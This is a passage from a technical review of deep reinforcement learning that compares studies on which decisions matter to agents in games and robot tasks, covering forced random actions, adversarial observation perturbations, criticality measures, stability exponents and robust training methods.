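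The pole also doesn't have to fall during the two forced steps. The lower limit assumes that every command the attacker doesn't override brings the system closer to balance, but nothing guarantees this for a policy trained by PPO, like the one Sun and colleagues attacked. If two hard pushes leave the pole tilted and moving faster than it ever did in training, the policy may respond badly and make it fall.

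## Which decisions matter when nobody is attacking?

Even without an attacker, an agent can take a wrong action because it has learned something badly or because a motor slips. Researchers study the effect of such errors by overriding a policy's decisions. Some replace a few decisions and measure how much return the agent loses, while others replace most of them and measure how much it keeps. The two methods give very different impressions of how many decisions matter, sometimes in the same game.

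### The cost of a run of random actions

Grushin and colleagues define the true criticality of a step as the return an agent can expect to lose if it acts at random for n steps in a row and then goes back to its policy:

true criticality of step t = E[return with the policy throughout] − E[return with n random actions from t, then the policy]

Both returns are discounted sums of the rewards from step t onward. When n is 1, the true criticality is the average error cost of all available actions, including the policy's own choice. McNamee and Chockler (2021) had scored single decisions in almost the same way in *Causal policy ranking*.

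Grushin and colleagues prefer this average loss to a variance like the one Karino and colleagues used. They give an example with 21 actions. In one state, the policy's action leads to a return of 100 and the other 20 actions lead to −100. In another state, the returns are evenly spaced from −100 to 100, and the policy again picks the best action. A random action loses about 190 on average in the first state and 100 in the second, but the variance is 1,814 in the first and 3,667 in the second, so ranking by variance wrongly puts the second state first.

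The researchers estimated true criticality by saving a game at a chosen step and replaying it from there with different random actions. They replayed it at least ten times, until the average loss was accurate to about 0.2. They did this at one step in each of 1,000 episodes, for runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. For both Pong and Beamrider, a game in which the player steers a ship and shoots at enemies, they tested one policy trained with A3C and one trained with APE-X, a variant of DQN. The Pong policies won nearly every point, while the Beamrider policies played at an intermediate level.

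In Beamrider, a single random action had very little effect on the A3C policy's return in most situations. Sixteen random actions in a row usually lowered the return, even in situations where one had been harmless.

The APE-X policy for Pong also lost little from a few random actions, even at steps where the network's output suggested that the choice mattered. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that their Pong policy could recover from one wrong move. But after a run of random actions had made the APE-X policy lose a point, it sometimes lost a second one even though it was choosing its own actions again. In some cases this second loss was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

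### A quick estimate and a safety margin

These measurements took about a week of computing for the four policies, so an agent can't make them while it plays. Grushin and colleagues therefore tested a quicker proxy, the gap between the network's highest and lowest outputs for the available actions. These outputs are Q values for APE-X and the logarithms of the action probabilities for A3C. The proxy is a slightly modified version of Lin and colleagues' preference rule.

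The proxy is a noisy guide to true criticality. In Beamrider, many steps with the highest proxy values had a true criticality of about zero for short runs of random actions. In Pong, the A3C network seemed to underestimate the importance of a range of situations in the middle of the scale.

Grushin and colleagues turn the noisy proxy into a safety margin. They collect the measured losses for steps with similar proxy values. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which 95 percent of these expected losses stay within a tolerance the user chooses. For example, a margin of 4 means the agent can probably take four random actions without exceeding that tolerance. On episodes reserved for testing, the underlying 95 percent limits held in 93 to 100 percent of cases.

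They then checked whether the margins in Beamrider shrink before the agent loses its ship. The table gives the margins as numbers of random actions and the tolerance in units of discounted reward.

| Policy | Tolerance | Average margin | Margin one step before the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| A3C | 0.5 | 3.09 | 0.53 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.72 | 2.00 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 9.20 | 2.48 |

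The margins do shrink before a loss. Just before a loss, the proxy was among the highest 5 percent of all values in 47 percent of cases for the A3C policy and 22 percent for the APE-X policy. Chance alone would give 5 percent, so the proxy does contain information about danger, and Grushin and colleagues suggest using it to direct a human supervisor's attention. But it missed more than half of the losses for each policy. The same test wasn't possible in Pong, because those policies hardly ever lost a point.

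### Why the last step before a crash can look unimportant

True criticality would be a poor warning of these losses. It measures how much worse the agent does when something disturbs its policy, and if the policy is already steering the ship into an enemy, a disturbance can't make things much worse.

Suppose a shot is coming and the ship can move left, stay or move right. Moving left avoids the shot and gives an expected return of 9. The other two actions lose the ship and give a return of 0, so a random action has an expected return of 3. A policy that moves left has V = 9, and its true criticality is 9 − 3 = 6. A policy that stays has V = 0, and its true criticality is 0 − 3 = −3. A random action would improve this second policy's prospects because it might move the ship out of the way.

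The same state is therefore decisive for the good policy but not for the bad one. If a mistake in any state barely reduces a policy's return, the policy may be very good at recovering, or its return may already be so low that a mistake can't reduce it much further.

The proxy can still be high before a loss that the policy itself causes. The network has learned from many similar scenes in which the choice of action mattered, so its outputs may be far apart even when the highest one is for the wrong action. Grushin and colleagues also considered measuring losses against the best possible policy, which would remove the problem, but rejected this because it requires finding that policy first.

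Even for competent policies, true criticality depends on how the agent plays. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pong. A policy that keeps the ball centred on its paddle can make some mistakes without losing the point, while one that catches the ball with the paddle's edge may lose the point after a single mistake.

### How many decisions can a policy do without?

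In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) replaced most of a policy's decisions with a simple default, repeating the previous action, and looked for the decisions that the policy needed.

They first ranked the states by importance. In each of many episodes, they chose at random whether the policy or the default would act in each state the agent entered. They counted an episode as a success if its return passed a threshold and as a failure otherwise. A state ranks high if episodes tend to succeed when the policy acts in it and fail when the default does. The ranking formulas come from software testing, where programmers look for a faulty line of code by comparing the lines that ran in failed tests with those that ran in successful ones.

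Pouget and colleagues then let the policy act only in the highest-ranked states and used the default action everywhere else. They added states in order of rank until the agent reached 90 percent of its original score. For Atari games, they treated the score of random play as zero. The table gives the share of steps at which the policy was acting when the agent reached that 90 percent level. The second column is a control in which they ranked the states at random. In the last column, the default was a random action instead of repeating the previous one.

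| Task | Steps needed, ranked states | Steps needed, random ranking | Steps needed, ranked states, random default |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 22 percent | 69 percent | 61 percent |
| Pong | 42 percent | 78 percent | 96 percent |
| Breakout | 54 percent | 99 percent | 95 percent |
| Qbert | 84 percent | 100 percent | never reached |
| Space Invaders | 93 percent | 100 percent | 95 percent |
| Phoenix | 97 percent | 92 percent | 71 percent |
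| StarGunner | 99 percent | 100 percent | 98 percent |

CartPole needed the fewest decisions. In 13 of the 17 Atari games where the method worked, the policy had to act at at least 84 percent of the steps.

Pouget and colleagues emphasise the share of states, which is a more favourable number. In Breakout, the policy had to act in only 10 percent of the states, but those states made up 54 percent of the steps because the agent visits some states far more often than others. Attacks are measured in steps, so 54 percent is the figure to compare with them.

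In six more Atari games (Alien, Bank Heist, Boxing, Chopper Command, Road Runner and Yars' Revenge), the agent never got back to 90 percent of its score, however many of the ranked states Pouget and colleagues added. But the default also acted in any state that had not come up during the ranking, and such states were sometimes very common. In Boxing they made up 75 percent of the states the agent visited, and the agent recovered only about 30 percent of its score. The results therefore don't show that every decision in these games matters.

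A milder version of this problem probably inflates some of the other figures. The ranking groups situations crudely, treating two Atari images as the same state if they look the same after being shrunk to 18 by 14 pixels. When Pouget and colleagues instead grouped Breakout images by the positions of the ball and paddle, the share of steps needed fell from 54 to 41 percent. In Phoenix, their ranking did worse than a random one. The percentages are therefore upper limits on how many decisions these policies needed, just as the attack counts are upper limits on how many steps an attacker needs.

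Pouget and colleagues also compared the good CartPole policy, which always kept the pole up for the full 200 steps, with one whose training they had stopped early and which lasted 97 steps on average. The two policies chose the same action in about 64 percent of all states, but in 80 percent of the states ranked in the top tenth for the good policy. They suggest that training gets the most important states right first.

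### Why the replacement action matters

Pouget and colleagues say that the choice of default did not affect their conclusions, and in most games it changed the share of steps by 10 percentage points or less. But when the default was a random action, the share rose from 42 to 96 percent in Pong and from 22 to 61 percent in CartPole, the two tasks in the table that had seemed to need the fewest decisions.

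The reason may be that repeating the previous action often continues what the policy has already decided to do. Suppose a paddle has to move up five places within 12 steps to meet the ball, and the policy moves it there and then holds it still. The policy needs to make only two of the 12 decisions, one to start moving and one to stop, because repeating the previous action covers the other ten steps.

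If the default repeats the previous action, two decisions are enough. The policy chooses "up" once, which the default repeats four times, and then "stay", which the default repeats until the ball arrives. If the default always leaves the paddle still, the policy has to make all five upward moves itself. If the default moves the paddle down, the policy has to act at nine of the 12 steps, because it has to undo every downward move as well as cover the original distance. There is only enough time to undo three downward moves, so a fourth would lose the point.

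So the same 12 steps contain two, five or nine necessary decisions, depending on the replacement. Pouget and colleagues' 22 percent in CartPole may partly reflect the fact that a policy can balance a pole while making a fresh decision only every few steps, which is different from having a few decisive moments. In the paddle example, no single wrong move does any harm, because the policy would have time to correct it.

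### Learning which steps to leave to chance

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, the mask, to find the unimportant steps. At every step, the mask either lets the policy act or replaces its action with a random one. Training pushes the mask to keep the return as close as possible to that of the undisturbed policy, and can add a bonus for randomizing more actions. The important steps are those where the trained mask lets the policy act.

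With the mask in place, ten agents in games from Pong to card games came within 0 to 15 percent of their original return, about 5 percent on average. This is weak evidence of how many decisions they could do without, because the bonus was zero in five of the ten games, and without it a mask that never replaced an action would have been a perfect solution.

In a second, more informative test, Cheng and colleagues interfered with the agent at the 10, 20 or 30 percent of steps that the mask rated most important, and measured how far its win rate fell. They repeated this with steps chosen by other rules. One was EDGE, a method that Guo, Wu and colleagues published in 2021, which fits a statistical model to recorded episodes to find which steps best predict the final reward. Another rule picked the steps with the highest state value V. To interfere with the agent, Cheng and colleagues followed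 EDGE's procedure, which Grushin and colleagues describe as replacing the policy's action with a random one.

The table shows how many percentage points the winning rate fell. All the figures, including those for EDGE, come from Cheng and colleagues' own runs. Breakthrough is a board game played with pawn-like pieces, and DouDizhu is a three-player card game.

| Game | Mask, 10 percent of steps | Mask, 20 percent | Mask, 30 percent | EDGE, 10 percent | Highest V, 10 percent |
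|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 85 | 86 | 87 | 63 | 0.4 |
| Breakthrough | 89 | 96 | 98 | 7 | 18 |
| Connect 4 | 35 | 72 | 86 | 33 | 26 |
| DouDizhu | 30 | 33 | 35 | 0.3 | 19 |

The effect is clearest in Pong, where each episode was a single ball and the agent won about 91 percent of them without interference. Interfering with the tenth of the steps that the mask rated most important made it lose nearly every ball, and interfering with two or three times as many did almost no further harm. Interfering with the same number of steps where V was highest did no harm. Like Kos and Song's value rule, choosing steps by highest V probably picks moments when the agent has already won the point. Bunching is unlikely to explain the difference, because the steps with the highest V probably also come in unbroken runs.

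This is some of the best evidence that timing matters for errors that aren't caused by false observations. But the comparison includes only rules that try to find important steps, not interference at random times. A rule can do worse than random timing, as choosing by V probably did in Pong.

In other tasks, the damage is less concentrated in a few decisions. In Connect 4, it kept growing as Cheng and colleagues interfered with more moves. A CartPole agent that normally earned the maximum reward of 500 lost 128 of it when 10 percent of its steps were disrupted, 198 at 20 percent and 332 at 30 percent. In balancing tasks, then, harm seems to grow with the amount of interference, as it did when Haroon and colleagues blocked the signals to their pendulum.

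The mask sometimes picks out steps far from the end of an episode. In one game of Connect 4, it marked the agent's first move, a piece in the centre column, along with the last two moves, which secured the win. In a simulated penalty shoot-out between two humanoid robots, it marked the kick but not the flight of the ball. *MAGIC-MASK*, which extends the method to teams of agents, lists heavy computation and limited coverage of situations as weaknesses of the original.

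### Agents that pay for every decision

The policies in these studies learned to act at every step, so nothing in their training discouraged them from relying on unnecessary decisions. By contrast, in *Lazy-MDPs*, Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could leave any step to a default policy, usually one that acts at random, and that lost a small amount of reward, η, whenever they chose an action themselves.

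Jacq and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to take control exactly when the advantage of doing so exceeds the penalty. With a random default, this advantage is

max Q(s, ·) − average Q(s, ·)

where Q already takes future penalties into account. Apart from the penalties, this equals Grushin and colleagues' true criticality for one random action, provided that the policy always chooses the action with the highest Q.

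In a small maze, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. After the penalty rose from 0.008 to 0.05, the agent took control only at the passages between rooms and near the treasure. In Breakout, the agent took control only shortly before it had to hit the ball.

They also trained such agents on six Atari games where good strategies are hard to discover. In Gravitar, an agent that controlled fewer than 10 percent of its steps scored nearly as high as a standard DQN. In Zaxxon, an agent that controlled fewer than 30 percent of its steps reached 80 percent of the DQN's score, and in Private Eye, one that controlled 20 percent slightly outscored the DQN. In Frostbite, an agent with a low penalty scored twice as high as the DQN, perhaps because the random steps helped it explore.

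These shares are much lower than most that Pouget and colleagues found, but the games are different and the scores aren't comparable. Jacq and colleagues count zero points as 0 percent, so random play can contribute to the result, and the standard DQN may be a weak baseline in games that are hard to explore. More importantly, their agents trained with random actions mixed in with their own, so they could learn a way of playing that tolerates them. An ordinary policy that suddenly loses most of its decisions ends up in situations it has never had to handle. The results show that an agent can learn to play some games well with few decisions, but not how many an existing policy needs.

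### One fatal error, many necessary decisions

In Breakout, Qu and colleagues ruined a DQN policy's game by perturbing about 1 percent of the frames. A different Breakout policy, studied by Pouget and colleagues, had to act at 54 percent of the steps to keep 90 percent of its score. These results would be compatible even if they came from the same policy, because a few errors can ruin a game that takes many correct decisions to play well.

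The 100-step route with three junctions shows how far apart these two numbers can be. If an error at one of the 97 ordinary steps lowers the reward by 0.001, as before, the policy only has to act at the three junctions. The agent keeps 0.903 of its reward even if every other action is wrong.

Now suppose that each ordinary error costs 0.005. This is still 200 times less than a wrong turn at a junction, but errors at all 97 ordinary steps would now cost 0.485. To keep 90 percent of the reward, the agent can afford only 20 of them, so the policy has to act at the other 77 ordinary steps and at the three junctions:

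| Cost of an ordinary error | Steps where one error is fatal | Steps where the policy must act to keep 90 percent | Share of the total error cost at the junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 | 3 | 97 percent |
| 0.005 | 3 | 80 | 86 percent |

The share of necessary decisions rises from 3 to 80 percent, but the route remains almost as fragile at a few states as before. StarGunner's 99 percent is therefore not evidence against the claim that fragility is concentrated in a few states, nor would a low share support it. In the example of the paddle with 12 steps, two decisions were enough when the default was to repeat the previous action, even though no single wrong move would have lost the point.

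On this route, the harm from ordinary errors simply adds up. In many tasks the errors also interact, because each one changes the state in which the next occurs. For example, in Grushin and colleagues' results for a single Beamrider policy, one random action was harmless at most steps, but sixteen in a row usually did harm. A ranking based on single actions would therefore have missed much of what the policy was doing.

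Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, therefore rank groups of states instead of single states. They replace the policy's decisions in many random combinations of states, look for states whose decisions tend to affect the score together, and test each group by letting the policy act only in that group's states. In the Atari game Krull, this method recovered more of the score than Pouget and colleagues' ranking did for the same share of policy decisions. Levin and Chockler infer that Krull has a set of states that are neither especially common nor individually important but together account for much of the reward. Grouping also improved results in Bowling when they counted states rather than steps, but it did not help in every game they tried.

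## Does the concentration come from the task or from the policy?

The concentration comes from both the task and the policy, and the mix differs between tasks. In Pong, the ball reaches the paddle's side at a certain moment whichever policy is playing, so the task largely fixes which states are decisive. In simulated walking, one trained policy often falls from a position in which another keeps walking, so much of the damage is due to the policy. No experiment has yet measured how much each cause contributes at each step of an episode.

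If the concentration comes from the task, then at some moments a mistake is hard for any player to recover from. If it comes from the policy, the network may be especially easy to push into a wrong action at certain moments, or it may recover badly from states that were rare in training.

### Splitting the cost of an error

The error cost V(s) − Q(s, a) mixes what the task does with what the policy does. To separate them, let V* and Q* be the values for a perfect player. Then

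V(s) − Q(s, a) = [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] + [(Q*(s, a) − Q(s, a)) − (V*(s) − V(s))]

The first bracket is how much return an optimal policy would lose by taking the wrong action, which is the task's share. The second is how much the error widens the gap between the policy's return and the optimal return, which is the policy's share.

Suppose a walking robot's policy has an expected return of 900, and a perfect controller would get 1,000. After one wrong movement, the perfect controller could still get 990, but the policy gets only 300 because the robot stumbles and falls. The error lowers the policy's return by 600. The task accounts for 10 of that, since even a perfect controller would lose that much, and the policy accounts for the other 590. At the edge of the cliff in Karino and colleagues' maze, by contrast, a perfect player who steps into the drop loses just as much as the policy does, so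 the policy's share is zero.

The policy's share can also be negative, for example when the policy is about to crash anyway and has nothing left to lose.

For an attack through false observations, susceptibility matters too. Let A(s, ε) be the set of actions that a perturbation of size ε or less can bring about in state s. The most that one perturbation can cost there is

harm(s, ε) = max over a in A(s, ε) of [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

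### The argument for the task

The main argument that the concentration comes from the task is based on how easily attackers mislead undefended networks. Sun and colleagues' method for crafting perturbations reportedly never failed. If a perturbation can cause almost any action in almost any state, A(s, ε), the set of actions an attacker can induce, is nearly the same everywhere. Differences in susceptibility then can't explain why some steps matter more than others, so where the policy is fragile depends on how much a wrong action reduces the return.

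Even if the premise is true, the argument doesn't show that the concentration comes from the task alone, because the damage an error does depends partly on how well the policy recovers. The argument rules out the idea that networks are easier to mislead in decisive states, but poor recovery could still be a cause.

The premise has some support. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed a perturbation for one randomly chosen image and added it to every image of a different episode. The policies were double DQNs. The table gives the drop in score as a percentage of the gap between the normal score and the score from taking the worst action at every step.

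| Game | New perturbation for each image | Same perturbation throughout | Random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 99.5 | 100 | 4.5 |
| CrazyClimber | 75.0 | 98.0 | 5.4 |
| RoadRunner | 82.1 | 96.1 | 2.7 |
| BankHeist | 64.6 | 76.4 | 7.8 |
| JamesBond | 9.8 | 61.2 | 3.8 |
| TimePilot | 81.5 | 51.7 | 3.1 |

In five of the six games, the single perturbation did more damage than perturbations computed separately for each image. In JamesBond, this was because it kept pushing the policy towards the same action, which prevented the player from jumping far enough over obstacles. The separate perturbations caused a different mistake each time. In CrazyClimber, 71 percent of the changed actions became the same action, and the player got stuck.

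A perturbation computed in one game often worked in another, but the results depend on how the perturbation is computed. In the same test, perturbations computed with a second method did 100 percent damage in Pong, 12 percent in BankHeist and 2 percent in JamesBond.

Korkmaz explains the pattern with a simplified policy that scores each action a by a weighted sum of the inputs, w_a · s, and takes the action with the highest score. An attacker who wants action b can add a small multiple of its weights, εw_b, to the image. This raises the score of b by the same amount in every state, whatever is on the screen. Action b overtakes the preferred action a when

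ε > (gap between their scores) / (w_b · w_b − w_a · w_b)

Korkmaz's proof assumes that the gap stays between two fixed bounds, so that one value of ε is enough everywhere. Suppose the denominator is 10, and the gap is 0.1 in ordinary states and 0.5 in decisive ones. The attacker then needs an ε of 0.01 in ordinary states and 0.05 in decisive ones. If ε is capped at 0.1, the policy is equally easy to mislead in both. If it is capped at 0.02, the attacker can change the action only in ordinary states, where it hardly matters. So whether susceptibility is uniform depends on the size of the perturbation, and the argument that the concentration comes from the task is strongest for large perturbations.

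Korkmaz's experiment can't show how uniform susceptibility was in practice, because it measures the return of a whole episode. A perturbation that changed the action in only half the states could still make the agent lose every point in Pong. We would need to know the share of steps at which the action changed. Korkmaz uses this share to calculate percentages like the 71 percent above, but doesn't report it separately.

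### Susceptibility step by step in Pong

*CROP* (2021) comes closer to measuring susceptibility state by state. It gives each state a certified radius, a size below which no perturbation can change the action. The method first smooths the policy by averaging its action values over 10,000 noisy copies of each image. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the radius is

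r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With values of 0.55 and 0.50, r is 0.06σ. With 0.80 and 0.50 it is 0.42σ, nearly seven times as large.

In Pong, the radius rose and fell about once every 80 steps, in time with the points. It was small while the ball flew towards the opponent, grew after the opponent hit the ball back, and rose fastest as the ball approached the agent's paddle. All the training methods tested on Pong produced similar patterns.

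So the guarantee was strongest when a mistake mattered most, which suggests that Pong policies are harder to mislead in decisive states than in others. If that's right, mistakes in decisive states must do enough extra harm to outweigh the policies' lower susceptibility there, since the damage is still concentrated in those states. This supports the task explanation better than uniform susceptibility would.

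However, the radius is only a lower limit on the perturbation an attacker needs, and it applies to the smoothed policy. The formula also depends only on the averaged action values, so it would not reflect any tendency of the network to react more strongly to tampering when the ball is close. Wang and colleagues' results in Enduro suggest that a network might react this way.

Susceptibility depends on the task as well as the policy. For every training method that *CROP* compares on both games, the policies had much larger radii in Freeway than in Pong. Within each game, the radii also depended on how the policy was trained.

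### Do small errors grow or die out?

The policy's share of the error cost depends on what happens after a mistake. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly two nearly identical situations drift apart. If the initial difference is d₀, the difference after t steps is roughly

d(t) = d₀ × e^(λt)

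where λ is the largest exponent. The difference grows if λ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. If λ is positive but the robot's movements stay within a limited range, the system is chaotic. Its long-term course then depends on details too small to measure.

The experiments covered seven simulated control tasks with no randomness, using policies trained by SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3, two standard methods for continuous control, and by Dreamer V3. In the simple tasks, moving a point to a target and balancing a pole on a cart, λ was negative for SAC and TD3 but positive for Dreamer V3. All three collected high rewards, so in these tasks the policy determined whether small errors died out.

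λ was positive for all three algorithms in the four tasks with a two-legged walker or a running robot. This could mean that the tasks are hard to stabilise or that the algorithms share a weakness. Young and Pugeault also tested a controller that did nothing. Its λ was zero in every task, and they concluded that the tasks alone are not sensitive to small changes. But a walker without control presumably collapses, and the motions of two robots lying on the floor are unlikely to diverge, so this result is weak evidence about walking.

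With Dreamer V3 in the walking task, λ was 0.161 per step. At that rate, a difference doubles every 4.3 steps, so a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 57 steps. In an example with SAC, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees noticeably changed the total reward.

A chaotic policy can lose little reward from an error, even when the resulting differences grow. When Dreamer V3 balanced the pole, the movements diverged but the rewards converged, because the cart and pole stayed within a region where every position gave a high reward.

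### The same robot with a steadier policy

Better evidence on the cause comes from changing the policy and keeping the robot. In a follow-up, Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, took policies that had already learned their tasks and trained them further for stability. They recorded 128 runs of each policy and kept the one with the highest reward as a reference. During the extra training, the policy earned reward only for staying close to the reference run and moving along it:

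reward = 1 / (κ²d² + 1)

Here d is the distance between the robot's next observation and the one it should have reached, and κ² is 17/3. The reward is 1 when d is 0 and 0.15 when d is 1.

For SAC, this cut λ by a factor of 8 to 56 in six standing, walking and running tasks, while the scores in the original tasks stayed similar or improved. In the humanoid walking task, λ fell from 0.192 to 0.0034, so a small difference took about 204 steps to double instead of 3.6. The score rose slightly, from 920 to 940. The robot and its physics were the same before and after, so most of the original instability must have been avoidable.

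PPO policies improved much less. The paper describes the reduction as roughly tenfold for both algorithms, but its results for PPO show a threefold reduction at best and a slight increase in one task. PPO had also hardly learned the three humanoid tasks, scoring less than 85 out of about 1,000. λ was already low in those tasks, but low sensitivity is easy to achieve if the robot doesn't walk.

The reward may be partly responsible. The original reward for humanoid walking depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso, so a policy gets no direct reward for controlling the rest of the body. Young and Pugeault argue that this lack of constraint lets small differences grow. The reward is formally part of the task, but a designer can change it without changing what the robot has to do, so task and policy are less clearly separate than they are in the formula.

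None of this shows *when* the differences grow. An exponent of 0.16 could come from steady growth or from short bursts, for example each time a foot lands. The 2024 method rescales the differences every 10 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps gives 100 separate growth rates. Comparing those rates would show whether the growth is concentrated, but Young and Pugeault analyse only their average.

### Taking over from another agent

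An early example of bad recovery comes from Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player earns points by travelling along the lines of a grid. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a DQN agent that always began from the same position, then tested it with one line segment already filled in. This left the agent less work to do, but its reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

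A perfect player would have lost almost nothing, so nearly all of this loss comes from the policy. But no mistake in normal play could have led to that position, and an agent may do much better in states it can reach.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested agents on states that other agents had reached. They trained 160 agents, 10 for each combination of four algorithms and four simulated robots. They took states from the middle of each agent's best runs and let the other agents continue from there. An agent failed if the robot fell or the simulator otherwise ended the episode early.

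The table shows how often agents failed when started from states produced by PPO agents. The second column gives the failure rate of the agents that produced the states, and the last column gives the rate for PPO agents trained to withstand perturbed observations.

| Robot | Original agents | SAC | TD3 | Other PPO agents | Robust PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9 percent | 48.8 percent | 77.8 percent | 81.6 percent | 63.2 percent |
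| Walker2d | 0.0 percent | 14.5 percent | 25.0 percent | 70.1 percent | 75.1 percent |
| Hopper | 0.9 percent | 23.8 percent | 34.5 percent | 56.5 percent | 36.8 percent |
| Ant | 1.0 percent | 2.6 percent | 10.0 percent | 3.5 percent | 3.5 percent |

In Walker2d, the agents that had produced the states never fell, while other PPO agents fell from 70 percent of them. Those states were clearly recoverable, so the policies caused the falls. But the robot also matters. Even the worst algorithm failed from only a tenth of the states for Ant, which has four legs and is hard to knock over.

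Robust training helped only somewhat with Humanoid and Hopper, and not at all with Walker2d. An agent can learn to ignore small changes to its observations without learning what to do in an unfamiliar posture.

Lan and colleagues found that each agent tends to keep its balance by holding the upper body in a particular posture. When one agent takes over from another, it first has to move the robot from the other agent's posture into its own, and the robot may fall in the process. To prepare agents for this, the researchers started some training episodes from states the agent had visited in earlier runs, which differ from the states it currently visits because the policy keeps changing. This reduced SAC's failures more than threefold in most settings, and the agents performed as well as before in ordinary tests.

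Another agent's posture is probably much less familiar to an agent than the state it would reach after one wrong action, so the failure rates don't measure how often a single error leads to a fall. But they make it plausible that Sun and colleagues' hopping robot fell after one perturbed step partly because PPO hadn't learned to recover.

### Robust training can make sensitivity less even

If a policy is fragile because its network is easy to mislead, training the network to resist perturbations should help. The method that Zhang, Chen and colleagues published in 2020 adds a penalty during training. In the version for DQN, the penalty is

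Σ over s of max over s̃ near s of [ max over a ≠ a* of Q(s̃, a) − Q(s̃, a*) ]

where a* is the action the policy prefers on the true observation s, and s̃ is a slightly altered observation. The penalty is high if some small change would make another action look better. A version of this method gave the largest certified radii in Pong among the methods that *CROP* compares.

*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) compared how sensitivity varies over time in policies trained with and without this penalty. It measured sensitivity by how steeply the network's preference for its chosen action falls as the image begins to change. Sensitivity stayed fairly close to its average in the ordinary policies but jumped much more from one state to the next in the robustly trained policies for RoadRunner and Freeway.

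Susceptibility may therefore be roughly even across states only in undefended networks. The penalty could explain the change, because it sums over all states with equal weight. If the network can lower that sum by becoming steadier in most states, it may remain sensitive in a few difficult ones.

This would matter most if the spikes fell on decisive states, but Korkmaz didn't measure how much a wrong action in each state would reduce the return. The gradient is also an imperfect measure of susceptibility, since it describes only the effect of very small changes and not how large a change is needed to switch the action. Because the plotted values are standardised, a robust policy's spikes could still be lower than an ordinary policy's usual level.

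Robustly trained policies also keep some weaknesses of ordinary ones. In the 2021 paper, Korkmaz computed perturbations on ordinary policies and applied them to robustly trained policies for the same game. The perturbations caused 40 percent of the maximum damage in RoadRunner, 76 percent in BankHeist and 100 percent in Pong, while random noise of the same size caused at most 6 percent.

### Training against attacks on a few steps

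*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* concentrates training on the moments an attacker would choose. Its method, CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning), alternately trains a driving agent and an attacker on the same kind of left turn that Fan and colleagues used. The attacker may perturb at most 5 of an episode's 30 steps and earns reward only for collisions. Because attacked steps are therefore rare, CARRL stores them separately and makes them half of every training batch. It also limits how much the agent's action probabilities change when an observation is perturbed.

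The table gives collision rates under the few-step attack for CARRL and three of the six methods it was compared with. SAC-Lag adds a safety constraint to SAC, and DARRL trains against perturbations at every step.

| Largest change to an observation | CARRL | SAC-Lag | DARRL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 percent | 3.7 percent | 18.3 percent | 0 percent |
| 0.03 | 3.67 percent | 31.8 percent | 51.8 percent | 82.2 percent |
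| 0.05 | 4.40 percent | 50.5 percent | 57.8 percent | 87.3 percent |
| 0.07 | 38.67 percent | 61.3 percent | 65.2 percent | 90.0 percent |

At 0.03 and 0.05, SAC-Lag was the best of the other methods, so CARRL lowered the collision rate by 28 and 46 percentage points. (The paper's introduction sets the 46-point reduction beside the rate of 3.67 percent, but it belongs to the 4.40 percent.)

The junction, the traffic and the attacker's budget were the same for every method, so the task alone can't explain a range from 4 to 82 percent. Agents trained separately with the same method also differed. DARRL's collision rate at 0.05 had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between training runs.

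CARRL probably helps because its limit on changes to the action probabilities makes the agent harder to mislead, and because the agent drives more slowly. It averages 11.0 metres per second without an attack, compared with 13.0 for PPO. At the simulator's maximum braking, a car stops in 7.9 metres from the lower speed and 11.1 metres from the higher one. A wrong acceleration is easier to correct at the lower speed, so the policy has made some moments at the junction less decisive.

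The jump from 4.40 to 38.67 percent when the attacker could change the observation more suggests that dangerous moments remained and that lower susceptibility accounts for much of the improvement. If CARRL had learned to drive so that no few-step mistake could cause a collision, larger perturbations would have made little difference.

It is unknown whether the remaining failures are still concentrated. Perturbing up to five steps was enough to cause them, but the paper doesn't report when in the episode those steps occurred or compare the attack with one that perturbs steps at random times. Five steps are also a sixth of the longest possible episode.

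The training schedule also mattered. Against the few-step attack, a variant of CARRL trained against perturbations at every step did worse than CARRL itself. The paper's explanation is that the variant saw too little undisturbed driving to learn stable behaviour.

When the attacker could perturb every step, CARRL had 26.83 percent fewer collisions than this variant, but also 6.5 percent fewer successful turns. If both figures are percentage points, the share of episodes that ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn was about 33 points higher for CARRL. The car may have waited at the junction until time ran out, which is safer than crashing but still fails the task.

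### Experiments that would separate the causes

One test would be to save states from many episodes, force every possible action in each one, and let several policies continue from there. The task would be the likely cause of the concentration if errors did the most damage in the same few states for all policies, while the policies would be responsible if each had its own decisive states. The test should include several policies trained separately with the same algorithm, since Lan and colleagues and the results for DARRL show how much these can differ.

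Researchers have done parts of this. Grushin and colleagues forced random actions on two policies per game, but in separate episodes, so the two policies weren't tested in the same states. Lan and colleagues used the same states for many policies but forced no errors. Pouget and colleagues compared a good CartPole policy with a half-trained one, but only in the states important for the good one.

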